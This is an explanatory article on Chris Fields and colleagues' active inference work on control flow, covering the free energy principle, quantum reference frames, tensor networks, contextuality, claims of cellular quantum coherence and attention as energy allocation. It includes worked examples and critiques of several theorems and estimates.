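# Chris Fields and colleagues on control flow in active inference systems

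## Active inference and the need to switch between behaviours

Active inference is a mathematical theory of perception and action. It describes a living thing, or any other system that stays distinct from its surroundings, as predicting what it will sense next and then either revising its expectations or acting to make the prediction come true. The theory grew out of neuroscience, chiefly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and it rests on a more general claim, the free energy principle. Since 2021 the biophysicist Chris Fields, Friston and a changing group of co-authors have applied it to a problem that every organism has. An organism can do several things but lacks the resources to do them all at once, so something has to determine what it does now and when it switches. The group calls the order in which a system activates its capabilities "control flow".

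Fields has a degree in physics and a doctorate in philosophy, and since 2014 he has worked with the biologist Michael Levin and others at the Allen Discovery Center of Tufts University. His other regular co-authors are James Glazebrook, a mathematician at Eastern Illinois University, and Antonino Marcianò, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. The series began in December 2021 with a preprint of *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, in which Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) rewrote the principle in the language of quantum information. In July 2022, Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Free Energy Principle drives neuromorphic development* that limited energy pushes shape-changing systems towards a neuron-like form. Fields, Fabrocini and colleagues (2023) then turned to switching in *Control flow in active inference systems* and argued that a tensor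 network can always represent it. That paper was a preprint in March 2023 and appeared in June as two journal articles, of which *Control Flow in Active Inference Systems*, Part I, covers the classical and quantum formulations of the theory. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024) focused on energy in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, and Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) focused on attention and imagination in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* The most recent paper, from November 2026, is *What an Observer Reads off a Holographic Screen* by Oggad, Glazebrook and Fields (2026).

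### The free energy principle

A Markov blanket is the set of states through which a system and its environment influence each other. Once those states are known, knowing the external states does not help predict the internal ones, and vice versa. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inwards, and its active states carry it outwards. The membrane is the natural candidate for a cell's blanket, but a blanket is a division among states and need not be a surface in space.

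In the control-flow paper, Fields and colleagues state the free energy principle for any system that interacts with its environment weakly enough to remain identifiable over time. Such a system has a Markov blanket, and in the long run it behaves in a way that minimises the variational free energy measured at that blanket. They also give an equivalent version in physics terms, in which a system with a non-equilibrium steady state acts to stay near that state. Such a state lasts only while energy keeps flowing through the system, as a steady body temperature does.

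In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the engineer Bert de Vries (2026) separates the physics from the interpretation. The physical assumptions are random dynamics with Gaussian noise, a steady-state probability density, and a Markov blanket. From these it follows that the system's own states tend to drift back towards probable regions whenever noise knocks them away. Calling this drift "inference" also requires interpreting the internal states as representing a probability distribution over what is outside, for instance as its mean and spread. De Vries says that the dynamics do not force this interpretation. A "belief" in these papers is therefore a mathematical object, and a bacterium can have one without thinking anything, though critics dispute whether a principle this general explains much about any particular bacterium.

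Beliefs are defined relative to a generative model, which Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Five Fristonian Formulae* as a probabilistic specification of how unobserved causes influence measurable data. The model consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each cause before any data arrive, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each cause. In the free energy principle, the steady-state density serves as the generative model, so the model describes the world and also specifies the system's characteristic states, the ones it returns to for as long as it exists. A state can therefore be "surprising" because it is rare in the world or because it is bad for the organism, and both cases are the same mathematically.

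The variational free energy, F, is

F = KL[q(η) || p(η)] − E_q[ln p(b|η)] ≥ −ln p(b)

Here η stands for the states of the environment and b for the state of the blanket, which is the system's only evidence about the environment. The internal states encode the belief q(η). The prior is p(η), and the likelihood p(b|η) is the probability of the blanket state given the environment. E_q is an average weighted by q, and ln is the natural logarithm. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of ln(q/p) over all possible states, weighted by q, and is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

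The KL term, known as complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The average that follows, the accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for what the system senses. On the right, −ln p(b) is the surprise of the observation. F can never fall below this surprise, because F also equals the surprise plus the divergence between the belief q(η) and the correct posterior p(η|b), and a divergence is never negative.

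For example, food may be either present or absent, each with prior probability 0.5. A certain smell has probability 0.9 when there is food and 0.1 when there is none. Its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so when the smell arrives, its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The value of F depends on what the system then believes.

| Belief after the smell (food / no food) | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
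|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 |

Keeping the 50/50 belief adds no complexity but explains the smell badly. Certainty explains it best but adds too much complexity by moving so far from the prior. Bayes' rule gives the 90/10 belief, at which F equals the surprise exactly.

In this account, perception is the adjustment of q, which can lower F to 0.693 but no further. To lower F more, the system needs a different observation that is more probable under its model, and it can get one only by acting. The theory treats perception and action as one process because both lower F.

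### Scoring a course of action

Planning requires choosing between futures that nobody has observed yet. As Parr and colleagues point out, F cannot be used for this because it is a function of an observation. Active inference therefore scores each possible course of action, or policy, by its expected free energy, usually written G, which is the free energy the system should expect if it follows that policy. In the control-flow paper, Fields and colleagues split G into expected complexity, which they call risk, and expected inaccuracy, which they call ambiguity. A policy is risky if it leads away from the system's characteristic states, and ambiguous if it leads to places where observations give little information about their causes.

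Suppose the model now gives "food present" a probability of 0.9, as is characteristic of a well-fed animal. The chance of food is 0.5 if the animal stays put and 0.8 if it moves upwind. The risk, a KL divergence from the 90/10 distribution, is 0.511 for staying and 0.044 for moving. If the smell is as reliable as before in both places, ambiguity is 0.325 either way, so G is 0.836 for staying and 0.369 for moving. In de Vries's formulation, the probability of a policy is proportional to e to the power −G, so moving gets about 61 per cent. If the smell upwind were equally likely with or without food, ambiguity there would rise to 0.693 and the probability of moving would drop to 52 per cent. The same score thus favours both getting food and finding out where it is, so the model doesn't need a separate drive for curiosity.

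Variational free energy is a pure number, a property of probability distributions, whereas thermodynamic free energy is measured in joules and is what food or a battery provides. The two are connected because changing a belief means changing a physical state, which takes work. Organisms have to find the energy for that work outside themselves. Fields and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that an organism that stayed in a dark room forever would starve, which answers the old objection that avoiding surprise should lead it to do just that. The control-flow paper makes the same point about cells. A cell does not monitor its own actions directly and can only infer their effects from what the environment does next, so every action adds uncertainty that later observations may remove. Keeping still would avoid that uncertainty, but a cell that never moved would not replenish its energy, so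 it has to predict which actions will replace the energy they use.

### Barriers between behaviours

Even a bacterium has several ways of sensing and acting. Some pairs are incompatible, and others are compatible but would take too many resources to run together. In either case the system needs a mechanism that turns one capability on and keeps the others off.

Fields and colleagues repeatedly find mutual inhibition in biology, in which each process, while active, suppresses competing processes. To switch behaviours, a controller must therefore both start the new process and undo the old one's suppression of it. Both steps take energy, and the total energy required is a barrier between the two behaviours. In a cell, this energy may go into attaching phosphate groups to proteins, making other chemical modifications and producing new proteins from genes.

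Barriers make switching abrupt. If two processes inhibit each other equally, a slight advantage for the idle one changes nothing, because the active one still suppresses it. Once the advantage is large enough, the system switches completely. The newly active process then suppresses the other, so the system does not switch back at the point where it first switched. This dependence on the system's history is called hysteresis.

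*Escherichia coli* has groups of genes, called operons, for digesting particular sugars. The networks that regulate these operons inhibit one another, so the bacterium expresses the pathway for a sugar only when it detects that sugar in its surroundings. The standard example in the human brain is binocular rivalry. When each eye is shown a different scene, the viewer sees the two scenes alternately, because competing streams of visual processing suppress each other. Perception alternates in the same way with ambiguous drawings such as the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that seems to flip between two orientations.

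Planarian flatworms illustrate how the height of a barrier affects whether a change can be reversed. They regrow whole bodies from fragments, and the pattern of electrical potentials across their tissues helps to determine what grows where. By disturbing that pattern, experimenters have produced worms with the head shape of another species, and these heads eventually remodel themselves back to normal. Other disturbances produce a permanently two-headed worm, whose pieces regenerate as two-headed worms if it is cut up. In terms of barriers, the one between the borrowed head shape and the normal one is low enough for the tissue to cross back, while the one around the two-headed form is so high that the worm does not return. Fields and colleagues similarly describe the specialisation of cells in an embryo as a series of switches with barriers so high that the switches are in effect one-way.

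Fields and colleagues describe the neighbourhood of the steady state as a landscape with many local dips. Each dip is a loop of perceiving and acting, and the organism stays alive by moving among them. They also draw the landscape as a graph, with the loops as nodes and the routes between them as edges, and make the probability of each transition inversely proportional to the barrier along it. This rule looks like a convenience, since in chemistry the rate of crossing a barrier usually falls exponentially with its height. The biological cases, which are illustrations from the literature, make it plausible that inhibition, barriers and hysteresis go together at many scales, but they do not measure how much energy a worm or a brain uses to switch.

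### The boundary as an array of bits

Fields and colleagues restate the principle in quantum terms to say more about what a system switches between. They do this partly for a biological reason. They cite estimates that the energy budgets of cells are orders of magnitude too small for fully classical information processing at the molecular scale, which suggests to them that cells exploit quantum coherence. The evidence for this is thin. Simple models predict that coherence in a single large molecule lasts an attosecond (10⁻¹⁸ seconds) or less, and Fields and colleagues grant that coherence between molecules "remains experimentally elusive". But the restatement is useful even if cells turn out not to exploit coherence, because it replaces continuous influences with a finite number of bits, which makes it possible to count them and calculate the energy they require.

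The construction in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* starts with an isolated whole and divides it into two parts, A and B. If they interact weakly they are not entangled, meaning that each has a state of its own that one can specify without reference to the other. Everything that passes between them then passes through a boundary that one can treat as an array of N qubits, or quantum bits, each of which gives one of two answers when measured. The interaction energy takes the form

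H = β k T Σ αᵢ Mᵢ

where each Mᵢ is a yes/no question with the answer +1 or −1, the weights αᵢ add up to one, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and β, which is at least ln 2, grows as the system becomes less efficient. In each cycle A writes a string of bits on the boundary and B reads it, and then B writes and A reads. This boundary does the job of the Markov blanket. Variational free energy becomes, in the version of *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, the difference between the string a system last wrote and the string it reads next, or in other words between what it expected and what it got.

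A raw string of bits has no meaning until a quantum reference frame groups and compares the bits. In physics, the term covers measurement standards such as metre sticks and clocks, considered as physical objects. Fields and colleagues extend the term to include the whole process of measuring and acting that uses the standard, arguing that a metre stick is useless to an observer with no internal way of handling lengths. Their example is recognising your own laptop. Its size, shape and markings stay fixed and let you identify it, while the text on its screen, which you want to read, varies. One frame handles the identification and another the reading. They suggest that a human brain implements at least hundreds of thousands of frames. Each frame amounts to one perception-and-action capability, so control flow is the order in which a system deploys its frames.

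A frame's sector is the part of the boundary it acts on. To illustrate this, Oggad and colleagues compare qubits to stars that have no position and whose brightness is their weight. Each observer groups the qubits into its own constellations and gets only one value from each, the product of the +1s and −1s in it. A hundred qubits with one at −1 therefore give the same value as a hundred with forty-nine at −1, and two observers who group the same qubits differently can get different readings. Constellations may overlap, whereas the earlier papers usually keep sectors apart. A reading counts as faithful here if its energy levels are those of a system with one qubit per constellation. Oggad and colleagues prove that faithful readings are possible for every choice of weights only if the constellations amount, after a reversible recoding, to non-overlapping pieces. For example, if all the weights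 are nonzero, a reading is not faithful when two constellations share a qubit and each also has a qubit of its own.

Since A is isolated except for B, any energy it uses must come in across the boundary, and its waste heat must leave the same way. A has to set aside some of its bits for this, and those bits carry no information for A because it burns them as fuel. The 2022 quantum paper therefore divides the boundary into an observed environment, a memory and a sector for fuel and waste heat. This division applies only to A, and the bits it burns as fuel may be a meaningful output for B. A laptop keeps its power supply strictly separate from its keyboard and network connection, and *The Free Energy Principle drives neuromorphic development* describes such rigid separation as a critical difference between present-day computers and organisms.

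Inside a frame, information flows through what the group calls a cone-cocone diagram, which is easiest to picture as a tree. At the bottom are simple classifiers, each attached to one bit of the boundary. Arrows lead up from them, through as many intermediate layers as necessary, to a single top node that combines all the readings into one measurement result, such as "sugar ahead". A second set of arrows leads from that node back down to the boundary, where the result becomes an instruction for action, such as "keep swimming". The diagram has to commute, meaning that all routes between the same two points give the same result. When the arrows carry probabilities, this condition guarantees that the readings share one joint probability distribution. Where the condition fails, the system shows contextuality.

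All this takes a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 and Fields and colleagues derive in the 2024 paper. At temperature T, a change in entropy corresponds to an energy of T times that change, and the entropy of a system that could be in either of two states is k ln 2. Determining which state it is in and irreversibly recording the answer therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of thermodynamic free energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at body temperature. Some biological switches, such as the light-sensitive protein rhodopsin, come close to this limit, while those powered by the cell's fuel molecules, ATP and GTP, typically use about ten times as much.

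The energy required is tiny but never zero, and the fuel has to come in through bits that could otherwise have carried information. If A enlarges its fuel sector to power a more durable memory, it observes less of its environment. It can also keep coarser records, but then it loses detail. No finite system can read its whole boundary, so it never has complete information about its context. It must decide which frame to deploy next based on the part it has enough energy to measure.

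## Control flow as a tensor network

The simplest description of control flow is a table of probabilities. Fields and colleagues write it as a matrix, CF, whose entry P_ij is the probability that a system now using capability i will use capability j next. For example, an animal with three behaviours might have these probabilities:

| Now | Forage next | Feed next | Rest next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
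| Feed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The chance that a foraging animal is foraging two steps later is the sum of the probabilities of the routes through each behaviour it could have in between: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.28 for feeding and 0.06 for resting. In general, the probability of getting from i to k in two steps is Σⱼ P_ij P_jk. The two factors share the index j, and summing over j removes it from the result. Mathematicians call this operation contraction.

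A tensor is an array with any number of indices, and a matrix is a tensor with two. If the animal's choices also depended on whether it smelled food, CF would need a third index for the smell. A tensor network is a large array written as smaller arrays joined by contraction. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe many interacting particles, for which the full array quickly becomes too large to write down. The full array for sequences of behaviour also grows quickly. Three behaviours allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of ten, but the three starting probabilities and the nine entries of CF are enough to calculate the probability of every sequence, because the next behaviour depends only on the present one. Modelling an animal with a longer memory would require larger arrays to carry the memory from step to step.

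### Theorem 2

The main result of the control-flow paper, Theorem 2 in the March 2023 preprint, is that a system has non-trivial control flow if and only if a tensor network can represent its control flow. Fields and colleagues call control flow trivial if the system deploys only one quantum reference frame. Two frames commute if the order in which they act makes no difference. Frames that all commute with one another count as a single larger frame, so a system whose frames all commute also has trivial control flow. This definition is awkward for a theory of limited energy, since it counts control flow as trivial even in an animal that switches between two compatible capabilities only because it lacks the energy to run both.

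The proof begins by assuming that a tensor network represents the control flow. Each layer of the network is a chain of the form …T_ij T_jk T_kl…, so it is enough to consider one chain. Exchanging the indices of a link generally changes its value (T_jk ≠ T_kj). Fields and colleagues infer that the links do not commute and that the control flow is therefore non-trivial. For the converse, they observe that non-trivial control flow, at any one level of description, is a sequence of operations that each have some probability. Adding indices that record the order of the operations, then contracting over the indices that neighbours share, gives a chain. Repeating this at larger scales gives a layered network.

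The converse seems right, but it is a weak claim, since almost any process that happens in steps can take this form. It is also unsurprising in this field. Fields and colleagues note that nearly all active inference simulations of planning with discrete states already use factor graphs, which split a probability distribution into small tables joined by shared variables.

The other half does not hold as written. The counterexamples here are not from the paper. A system with one capability has the control matrix (1), which can be a tensor network because 1 = 1 × 1, even though its control flow is trivial. The step from asymmetry to non-commuting also fails, because asymmetry compares a matrix with its own transpose, while commuting is a relation between two operations. On a cycle of three states, "advance one" and "advance two" both have asymmetric matrices, but they commute, since doing both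 in either order leads back to the start. "Swap states 1 and 2" and "swap states 2 and 3" have symmetric matrices and do not commute. Requiring the network to contain at least two non-commuting frames could repair the theorem, but the theorem would then nearly restate the definition of "non-trivial".

Corollary 2 is that the tensor network of any system that obeys the free energy principle is a decomposition of the identity, the operation that leaves everything as it was. Fields and colleagues argue that such a system keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its steady state, so its control flow is a cycle on a large enough scale. But transition matrices multiply to the identity only if every switch is certain. After many steps, the animal in the table is foraging, feeding or resting with probabilities of about 56, 28 and 17 per cent, whatever it was doing at the start. Its return to a steady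 state erases the starting point, which the identity would preserve. The corollary could still hold for reversible quantum operations. It also holds if one describes the system so coarsely that "near the steady state" is its only state, but that description contains no switching.

### Depth, entanglement and separate objects

Tensor networks are mainly useful here for classifying controllers. Almost any controller has some tensor network, but different controllers need networks of different shapes. Fields and colleagues pick out two features of these networks. The first is depth, the number of layers. Each step up to a higher layer is a coarse-graining, which discards the details that the lower layer has summed over. The second is the number and position of contractions that entangle lower-level operations. The extreme case is a network called MERA (multiscale entanglement renormalization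 ansatz), which entangles every pair of lower-level operations at every level.

To recognise an object again, such as its own laptop, an agent needs a sector of its boundary that stays fixed while others vary. Corollary 1 states that an agent has several such sectors, each with its own state, if and only if a tensor network can implement its control flow. To distinguish two objects, the agent must be able to deploy frames independently, which requires a controller that splits into parts. Conversely, a controller that splits into parts makes the frames independent and so separates their sectors. Fields and colleagues add that the agent's generative model factors under the same condition, so the agent can revise its beliefs about a cup without revising its beliefs about the table.

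Because a tensor network is so easy to find, its existence cannot distinguish agents that perceive separate objects from agents that do not. The network's shape is more informative. Fields and colleagues propose that an agent can perceive things as having locations and nested parts only if its controller has layers, and that it can detect entanglement in space only if its controller resembles MERA. Someone could in principle test this by comparing what an animal can perceive with how it switches behaviours. The paper suggests using tensor networks when designing experiments but reports no such comparison.

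A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with readers interested in AI alignment, presented this part of the paper as relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the conjecture that very different minds, including artificial ones, will tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world itself has natural divisions. The connection is loose, because the corollary relates an agent's concepts to the structure of its own controller, and two agents with different controllers could divide the same world differently. To derive the hypothesis, one would also need a reason to expect their controllers to converge.

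### Networks that store sequences and networks that plan

To illustrate the classification by depth, Fields and colleagues trained two small artificial neural networks. Each state, A to J, was a ten-bit pattern, and the network had to produce the next state from the present one. The first network learned the ten-step cycle A→B→…→J→A. The second also learned three coarser cycles, two that skip every other state and one that goes A→D→H→A, bringing its total to 23 transitions. The networks had 10 input units, 50 or 200 hidden units, and 10 output units. After training on 3,000 randomly generated ten-bit inputs, both reached 100 per cent accuracy. Fields and colleagues wanted them to overfit, or memorise the training data without generalising, because a switch controller should not deviate from its pattern. For noisy inputs, they suggest a bidirectional associative memory, which is a two-layer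 feedback network, and report similar performance.

The result shows that an ordinary neural network can store these sequences, as expected with so few transitions. It does not test the theorem, because a network would have learned an arbitrary list of 23 pairs just as well. The simulation has no environment, no energy budget and no non-commuting frames. The network also does not determine when to switch from one cycle to another, which is the purpose of a controller. In the second task, A leads to B, C or D depending on a two-bit tag that indicates the cycle, and the experimenters supply the tag.

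The paper also describes how to implement control flow in topological quantum neural networks. These encode data as graphs with quantum numbers on their edges and nodes, and compute with a topological quantum field theory, whose results depend on how things are connected, not on distances. The amplitudes for getting from one set of graphs to another form a tensor, an array with many indices. Control flow can therefore include quantum steps, and in related work some of the same researchers treat standard deep networks as the classical limit of these topological networks. The simulation, however, used ordinary networks, and the paper does not report training a topological network to control anything.

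Samuel Wauthier and his colleagues at Ghent University and the University of Vienna have built working agents with tensor networks. Designers of active inference agents usually have to specify the generative model by hand. In *Tensor networks for active inference with discrete observation spaces*, Wauthier, Vanhecke and colleagues had a tensor network learn the model from observations instead. In a later journal article, *Planning with tensor networks based on active inference* (2024), Wauthier, Verbelen and colleagues used a matrix product state, a chain of small tensors, as the model and chose actions by active inference. They tested the agent in a T-maze, where the reward is in one of two arms, and in Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling through holes in the ice. It acted Bayes-optimally, meaning as well as anyone could with the same information. These agents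 don't depend on Theorem 2. Their tensor networks represent what the agent expects to happen, not, as in the theorem, the order in which an agent deploys its capabilities. The agents do show that tensor networks are practical for small planning problems.

### Contextuality

Contextuality is the lack of one joint probability distribution for all contexts. In a simple case, three yes/no questions can be asked only two at a time, and the two answers always disagree. Each pair of answers is possible on its own, but no set of three answers is consistent with all the pairs, because at least two of any three yes/no answers must agree. Fields and colleagues rely on their earlier result that frames which do not commute produce contextuality.

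They expect it in any agent that uses several such frames, because an agent sees only its own boundary. When the agent acts with one frame, it changes the environment, which may later change what the agent reads with another. An observer could account for this classically by measuring enough of the context, but that would require access to the whole environment, and a real agent cannot read even its whole boundary.

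To show contextuality in the strict sense, however, one has to subtract direct influences and find something left over, so a hidden cause is not enough by itself. If lighting a fire in one room warms the next, for example, a classical model can include the shift in temperature readings there. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, tried this with human choices. The 1,799 participants, recruited online, each chose one of two characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen* and one of two characteristics. They were told to match the story, in which Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Troll unattractive and evil, the Snow Queen beautiful and evil, and the old Finn woman unattractive and kind. Combining two pairs of characters with two pairs of characteristics gave four contexts, and each person saw only one.

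The test adds up the four correlations between the choices, with the sign of one reversed. It then subtracts 2, the most that a joint distribution allows, and the total change in average answers (coded +1 and −1) between contexts. A positive result indicates contextuality. Among people who matched the story correctly, the correlations came to 4, the maximum, and the averages changed by 1.548, which left 0.452 (99.99 per cent confidence interval 0.226 to 0.668). Much of the change in averages came from "kind", which 84 per cent chose over "evil" when the characters were Gerda and the Troll, but 37 per cent when they were the Snow Queen and the Finn woman. With the 8 per cent who answered incorrectly included, the result was 0.279, and the interval only just excluded zero (0.008 to 0.506). Similar tests on earlier experiments had found no contextuality.

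The control-flow paper cites this as a "quantum" context effect in human language. Cervantes and Dzhafarov are more careful, treating contextuality as a property of a set of random variables and pointing out that no known principle confines it to quantum physics. Each person answered in only one context, so the number describes a population of respondents and does not show one mind switching between incompatible frames. A follow-up, *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018), raises the possible criticism that choosing a character and choosing a characteristic are too different to pair in this way.

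The paper's other example is *Escherichia coli*. Researchers compared the bacterium's production of a lactose-digesting enzyme in lactose, in glucose and in a mixture of the two. The results for the mixture violated the law of total probability, under which the chance that the lactose genes are active should be a weighted average of the chances given each sugar. Fields and colleagues write that only non-classical probabilities can explain the discrepancy, but this claim is too strong. *A general quantum information model for the contextual dependent systems* (2011), which sets out the calculation, itself suggests that the violation may come from the bacterium's preference for glucose. Ordinary gene regulation predicts something similar, because detecting lactose in a mixture is a different condition from growing on lactose alone. As *Linear Superposition and Prediction of Bacterial Promoter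 Activity Dynamics in Complex Conditions* explains, cells given both sugars use up the glucose first and only then switch on the lactose gene strongly, so the gene's activity changes over time and does not settle at an average.

Researchers call such statistics "quantum-like". Fields and colleagues say the statistics have exactly the formal structure of quantum theory, but *Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007) gives the opposite reason for the term, that some violations of the law do not fit the conventional quantum model either. Quantum-like statistics do not require quantum hardware. Ando, Asano and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Dynamics Simulation of Interference Phenomenon for Physical and Biological Systems*, distinguish quantum-like modelling from the study of genuine quantum processes in organisms. They attribute the effects to interactions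 with the environment and simulate those interactions with classical dynamics.

A commenter on LessWrong took contextuality as a limit on active inference itself, and considered active inference a poor model of decisions under cognitive dissonance. One could model the person as two active inference agents and let the context determine which one acts, but the commenter thought this was becoming slippery. It would also leave the switching between the agents unexplained.

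### Do cells use quantum coherence?

Whether cells process information with quantum hardware is a separate question. The usual objection is that coherence decays too fast. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that an ion in a cell loses coherence over a nanometre in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. In *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells*, Fields and Levin (2021) use a simple collision model to estimate about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for a typical protein. They object that such models assume that collisions are independent, although the water around proteins is highly structured, and don't explain how coherence would leave the cell.

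Fields and Levin's main argument is the energy-budget estimate that the later papers cite. They assume that a cell is fully classical and calculate how much energy this would take. For a typical bacterium in the group that includes *E. coli*, they put the shapes of all its proteins at 2.6 billion bits and their locations at 36 million. They multiply the two bit counts to get 9.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. The cell's power of 20 femtowatts is enough for at most 6.7 million bits per second at Landauer's limit, and at that rate the cell could update its state about once every 450 years. They conclude that only membranes and internal boundaries hold classical information and that the chemistry in between stays coherent.

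The multiplication looks like a mistake. Bit counts of independent properties add, so two coins and three coins together take five bits, not six. With addition, the cell could update everything roughly once every six and a half minutes. That is still about 400,000 times too slow for signals that change a thousand times a second, but the original figure was too slow by a factor of about 10¹³.

A more basic difficulty is the assumption that a cell must use energy for every bit at every step, as a clocked computer does. In the classical picture, the molecules in a glass of water also have definite shapes and positions, which change constantly without an energy supply. Landauer's minimum applies to recording a result irreversibly, whereas thermal motion requires no energy from the cell. The energy budgets therefore give little support to the idea that coherence extends through the cell, even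 if the models of how coherence decays are crude.

Fields and colleagues suggest in their 2022 quantum paper that biologists may be overlooking coherence by dismissing its effects as noise. The control-flow paper cites a report of indirect signs of coherence in brains. Fields and Levin propose a more direct test. If the interior of a cell stays coherent, its two daughter cells should remain entangled for some time after it divides. Experimenters could isolate the daughters from each other, disturb a signalling pathway in one, and check whether the pair's behaviour violates a Bell inequality, which limits the correlations possible under any local classical explanation. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this.

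## Attention as a way of allocating energy

Attention favours some of a system's capabilities over others, which is necessary when the system cannot run them all at once. The standard account of attention in active inference relies on precision, the weight a signal gets when the system updates its beliefs. If the noise in a signal is Gaussian, the signal's precision is one divided by the variance of the noise, so noisier signals get less weight.

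Suppose a listener expects a sound to come from straight ahead but hears it 10 degrees to the right. If hearing and expectation are equally precise, the updated belief is halfway between them, at 5 degrees. If hearing is four times as precise as the expectation, the belief moves to 8 degrees. On this account, attending to the sound means raising the precision of hearing. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the part precision plays in action, from making decisions and plans to starting a movement.

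*An Active Inference Model of Covert and Overt Visual Attention* (Mišić, Koledić and colleagues, 2025) presents a working example in which each pixel of a 32-by-32 camera image has its own precision. Precision is highest near a movable focus of attention and near the largest red object in view. The researchers tested the model on the Posner cueing task, in which a cue directs attention to a place where a target may or may not then appear. Some cues were brief flashes of the target, and others were symbols that the model had to interpret. In 200 simulated trials of each type, the model generally responded faster with flashes than with symbols, and faster when the cue was correct, as people do. The researchers chose the shape of the focus by hand, so the results show only that adjusting precision can produce these effects. Precision in such a model is also a number that can be raised without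 using up any resource.

### The energy that a capability needs

Fields and colleagues try to fill that gap in their 2024 paper on thermodynamic cost. They argue that when energy is scarce, a controller has to feed it to one capability at a time. The energy that a quantum reference frame Q needs is

Ξ(Q) = f(n) β k T

Here n is the number of bits in the frame's sector, and f(n) is the number of bits the frame must change irreversibly to measure and act. As before, β is the system's inefficiency, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. When β is ln 2, its lowest possible value, each irreversible change uses exactly Landauer's minimum energy.

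If everything inside the frame is reversible, only writing the result on the boundary takes energy, so f(n) = n. This is the lowest possible value. For an ordinary binary tree, in which every step is irreversible, Fields and colleagues give f(n) = n² log₂ n. At body temperature and perfect efficiency, the formula gives these values:

| Bits in the sector | Reversible frame | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|
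| 16 | 16 changes, 4.7 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 1,024 changes, 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| 32 | 32 changes, 9.5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 5,120 changes, 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |

Doubling the number of bits doubles the energy for the reversible frame and multiplies it by five for the tree.

The expression for the tree probably grows too fast. Merging 16 bits two at a time takes only 15 steps, while the expression gives 1,024. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) gives the same expression for the number of bits needed to specify a weighted decision tree, and running a tree once does not normally require rewriting its whole specification. Still, f(n) can never be less than n, so a frame that reads enough extra bits will need more energy whatever the exact expression is.

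High precision and high resolution require different amounts of energy. Precision is how much a signal counts, and resolution is how many bits it contains. The magnocellular pathway, a fast route through the visual system, carries coarse signals that are poor for identifying objects but can still have high precision and capture attention. Recognising a particular face requires high resolution as well as high precision, so it takes more bits and more energy. Fields and colleagues conclude that when accurate identification matters, adjusting precision automatically directs energy too. They cite functional MRI, which detects active brain areas through changes in blood oxygen, as striking evidence. But those changes would look much the same if the blood supply followed demand, so they don't show that the blood supply directs attention.

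The formula has no term for precision, so a coarse signal needs the same energy whether it is weighted heavily or lightly. In *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025), Fields and colleagues add that precision itself requires energy, because a more precise signal changes beliefs more, and larger changes take more work. They don't estimate how much energy this requires.

Inefficiency also makes measurements worse. If the 16-bit tree had to draw all its energy through the bits it reads, it would take 64 times the minimum energy from each bit and disturb what it was measuring. A separate fuel sector lets the system get energy elsewhere and disturb what it observes less, much as animals see with their eyes and get energy through their gut.

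### A controller and its environment

A system that directs energy to one capability at the expense of the others needs boundaries that stop the others from taking it. Fields and colleagues infer that even compatible capabilities end up in separate compartments if they have to take turns. This partly repairs the control-flow paper's definition of trivial control flow, which ignored energy. In the newer account, the shortage of energy makes the capabilities behave as if they did not commute.

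Fields and colleagues also prove that only a system with several components can control its energy flows. They call a system "atomic" if it can be represented with a single frame. For that frame to be a well-defined computation, every term in the formula for its energy use must have a definite value, which leaves the system nothing to adjust. The proof relies heavily on the definition, since a system that could adjust its own energy use would not count as atomic.

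The controller in the 2024 paper supplies energy to all the other components, and two restrictions keep it from competing with them. The components can get energy only through the controller, because otherwise it could not stop them from running at the wrong time. The controller can get information about the outside world only through the components. If it could sense the outside world directly, the free energy principle would lead it to improve its own predictions rather than those of the whole system.

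With so little information, the controller can learn only how its distribution of energy affects the energy it will receive later. Fields and colleagues conclude that attention automatically prioritizes maintaining the energy supply, and that exploration must bring in at least as much energy as it uses. They mention species that reproduce once and then die as an exception. But the conclusion depends on the wiring they chose, so an organism whose controller received other signals could have other priorities.

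The 2025 paper describes a less strict version. Each capability reports how much energy it is using, and an executive component allocates energy according to these reports, current priorities and the total supply. When energy runs short, the executive can shut down some capabilities but not all of them, because some inputs, such as those from monitoring the body's internal state, can override it.

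The executive is itself an active inference agent, with its own boundary and an environment that consists mainly of the capabilities it regulates. In Fields and colleagues' example of *E. coli* in a culture dish, the whole cell's environment is the nutrient medium, while the executive is a set of gene-regulating pathways whose environment is the molecules inside the cell. Like any agent, the executive has to learn how its environment behaves, so its model of the capabilities is imperfect and it can't reliably calculate the expected free energy of a plan. Fields and colleagues suggest that imagination helps by letting the system try out actions internally and be surprised by the results.

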